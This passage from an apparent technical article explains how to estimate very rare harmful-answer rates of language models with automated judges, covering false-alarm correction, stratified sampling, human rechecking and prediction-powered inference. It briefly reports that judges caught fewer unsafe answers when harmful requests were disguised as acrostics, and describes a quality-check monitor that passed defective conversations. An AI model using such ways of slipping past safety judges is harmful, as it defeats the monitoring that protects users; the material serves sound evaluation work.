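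The judge's mistakes already matter at the rates laboratories report. In Sheahan and Carroll's test on about 100,000 public conversations, a single flagged answer corresponds to a rate of 0.001 percent. A judge with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would flag one answer on average, even if the model never failed.

Some failures can be detected without a judge. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) includes coding tasks in which running the code shows whether it fails. It reports estimates that mostly agree with direct counts, down to a few failures per 100,000. Few harmful answers in ordinary conversation can be tested that way.

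### Subtracting the false alarms

Solving the equation for p gives the standard correction:

p = (observed rate − f) / (t − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on medical screening tests, and gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in t and f. With the exact values from the example, the formula returns the correct rate of one in a million.

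The evaluator has to estimate f from safe answers that people have labelled. A 10 percent error in that estimate, or 10⁻⁵, shifts the corrected failure rate by 10⁻⁵/0.9, about eleven times the true rate. The corrected rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ if the estimate is 10 percent too low, and negative if it is 10 percent too high.

Even a relative error of 10 percent in f requires about 100 false alarms, and so about a million labelled safe answers. To bring the resulting error in the estimate of p down to a tenth of p, people would have to label about 12 billion safe answers. They could measure p directly to the same precision, without any judge, by labelling 100 million answers.

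Testing whether p is below a limit is no easier. The method in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate the judge reports. In the example, a limit of one in a million becomes 1.009 × 10⁻⁴. A model that never failed would have a reported rate of 1.000 × 10⁻⁴, less than 1 percent lower.

### The same judge in different strata

Stratification confines most of this problem to the low-risk traffic. The table shows the same judge applied to the three strata from the earlier example, with the failure rate in the low-score stratum set so that p is exactly one in a million.

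| Score | Share of traffic | True failure rate | Rate the judge reports | Share of flagged answers that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10⁻⁵ | 5% | 4.5% | 99.8% |
| Middle | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 47% |
| Low | 0.999 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.4% |

False alarms hardly matter in the high-score stratum, where a 10 percent error in f changes the corrected failure rate by only 0.02 percent of its value. In the low-score stratum, the same error is about 28 times the true failure rate. Nearly all of the hundredfold exaggeration in p comes from this stratum.

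The table assumes that f is the same in every stratum, which is unlikely. Answers to risky prompts include many careful refusals and warnings, and a judge may flag them because of their topic. If the judge raised false alarms in the high-score stratum as often as the judge in the *SARSteer* check did, it would report a failure rate of 17.5 percent instead of 5 percent. Subtracting the false-positive rate measured on ordinary answers would barely lower that figure, and subtracting the rate for risky prompts from the low-score stratum's result would give a large negative number.

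The evaluator therefore needs to measure f and t separately in each stratum, using answers drawn in the same way as those in the test. Pinterest does something similar by sending a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. A convenient set of old examples could give the wrong error rates, because the judge may make more mistakes on some kinds of content than on others.

The true-positive rate also varies with the type of prompt. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on answers to Chinese prompts, some of which disguised a harmful request as an acrostic, a text whose initial characters spell out a message. All seven judges caught a smaller share of the unsafe answers to the acrostic prompts.

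A judge's error rates can also change with the model it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large mark two models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong. The difference t − f, which the correction divides by, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the more accurate one look less accurate. A laboratory that measured its judge's errors on one model would need to measure them again on a new one.

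### What rechecking can and cannot find

People can remove most false alarms without estimating f by reading every answer the judge flags. In the earlier test plan, with 1,000 high-score prompts, 50,000 middle ones and 100,000 low ones, the judge would flag only about 65 answers. In a direct test of 100 million answers, it would flag about 10,000, of which about 90 would be real failures.

The reviewers also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirmed 1 percent of the 10,000 false alarms, they would add 100 false failures to the 90 real ones. Dobi and colleagues found that the majority verdict of three human reviewers had a lower false-positive rate than a single reviewer, by 1.9 percentage points in one policy area and 1.3 in another. A single reviewer must therefore have wrongly flagged at least that share of the safe test items in each area. Several people should read each flagged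 answer, especially in the low-score stratum, where one confirmed failure has a large effect on the estimate.

Rechecking flagged answers cannot show how many failures the judge missed, because the missed failures were never flagged. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case involving an agent that took orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. With no flagged conversations to recheck, no correction could recover the true rate from an observed rate of zero.

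The cause was partly a design error. The judge model's notes often described problems, but the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the notes described a possible bug in 125, but the check never failed a conversation because of these notes. A harm judge could miss a whole category of harm in the same way if its instructions don't mention that category.

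To estimate t, people have to read a random sample of unflagged answers too. This is practical in the high-score stratum, where reading all 955 unflagged answers would reveal about five missed failures. In the low-score stratum, only about one unflagged answer in 25 million is a missed failure, so the evaluator has to assume a value for t or use the estimate from a riskier stratum.

That assumption also affects the upper limit. If people confirm no failures in N trials and the judge catches a fraction t of failures, the rule of three gives a limit of 3/(tN) instead of 3/N. For the 100,000 low-score trials, the limit rises from 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ if the judge catches 90 percent of failures, and to 6 × 10⁻⁵ if it catches half.

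### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to correct the judge's average without estimating t and f separately. Suppose a judge flags 6 percent of 10,000 answers. People label a random 500 of them and find 5 percent are failures, while the judge flagged 7 percent of the same 500. The judge's rate was 2 percentage points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 6 − 2 = 4 percent. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, although a bad judge can make it less precise.

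A refinement multiplies the judge's verdicts by a number λ:

estimate = λ × (average verdict on all answers) + average of (human label − λ × verdict) on the labelled answers.

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and λ = 1 gives the simple version above. The best λ depends on how well the verdicts predict the human labels.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies this formula separately in each stratum, with its own λ, and combines the results using the stratum weights. Neyman's rule still gives the best allocation of human labels, but it now uses the spread of the human label minus λ times the verdict, so strata where the judge is unreliable get more labels relative to their size. In a test of whether summaries were faithful to their source documents, with ten strata based on the judge's scores,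 300 human ratings combined with the judge gave about the same precision as 600 without it.

In the three-stratum example, the best λ is about 0.99 for high-score prompts and 0.004 for low-score ones. With plenty of verdicts, the judge would reduce the number of human labels needed about ninefold in the high-score stratum but by less than 1 percent in the low-score stratum. A single λ for all the traffic would hide this difference.

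A small labelled sample can also leave the judge's mistakes uncorrected. With λ = 1 and 1,000 labelled low-score answers, there is a 90 percent chance that the judge and the human labellers agree on every answer. The correction is then zero, and the estimate stays at about 10⁻⁴. The method is right on average only because the other 10 percent of samples produce corrections that are far too large.

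*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates p, t and f together. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the values that make the human labels and the judge's verdicts most probable. It restricts t and f to ranges calculated from the human-labelled answers, which prevents a small sample from producing implausible error rates. A stratified version groups answers by the judge's confidence and estimates all three values within each group.

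The method was tested on two tasks, estimating how often a small model misclassified toxic comments and how often Alpaca-7B, an older open model, gave unsafe answers. The basic version lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with existing methods. The stratified version lowered it by up to about 23 percent on the first task and more than 30 percent on the second, with the largest gains when there were few human labels.

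The ranges can also introduce a bias that more data will not remove. Shen and colleagues prove that a small error in t has p/(1 − p) times the effect of an equal error in f. At one failure in a million, an error in f therefore has a million times the effect of an equal error in t.

Their ranges would not work in the low-score stratum of the example. If none of 1,000 labelled answers there is a false alarm, an equal-tailed 75 percent range for f runs from about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.1 × 10⁻³. The true value, 10⁻⁴, is below this range. The judge's observed rate is too, so the method would count every flagged answer as a false alarm and estimate a failure rate of zero.

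### Where the savings come from

A judge's scores can help choose which answers people label and can help correct the estimate afterwards. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured these two effects separately. They used the outputs of 19 question-answering systems and three collections of human preferences between answers. People had already labelled every item, so the researchers could hide the labels, reveal a quarter of them according to each method, and compare the resulting estimate with the result from all the labels.

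The baseline was stratified sampling with proportional allocation, using ten strata based on the scores. On the preference data, sampling without these strata gave a mean squared error 7 to 62 percent higher. With the strata in place, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1.0 to 5.3 percent, because the strata had already captured most of the useful information in the scores.

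Changing the allocation of labels had larger effects, in both directions. One rule gave more labels to the strata where the judge's scores suggested that human labels would vary more. It reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5 percent, but increased it by 71.7 percent for one. For that system, the judge was almost certain that the answers in the top stratum were good, so the rule cut the stratum's labels from 25 to 5. People rated only 77 percent of those answers as good.

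Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling, but for rare failures that would waste nearly all the human labels. People should instead read all the flagged answers and a large share of the unflagged high-score ones, then weight the results to account for each answer's chance of being read. They should also read some unflagged low-score answers, in case the judge is as overconfident there as it was about that top stratum.
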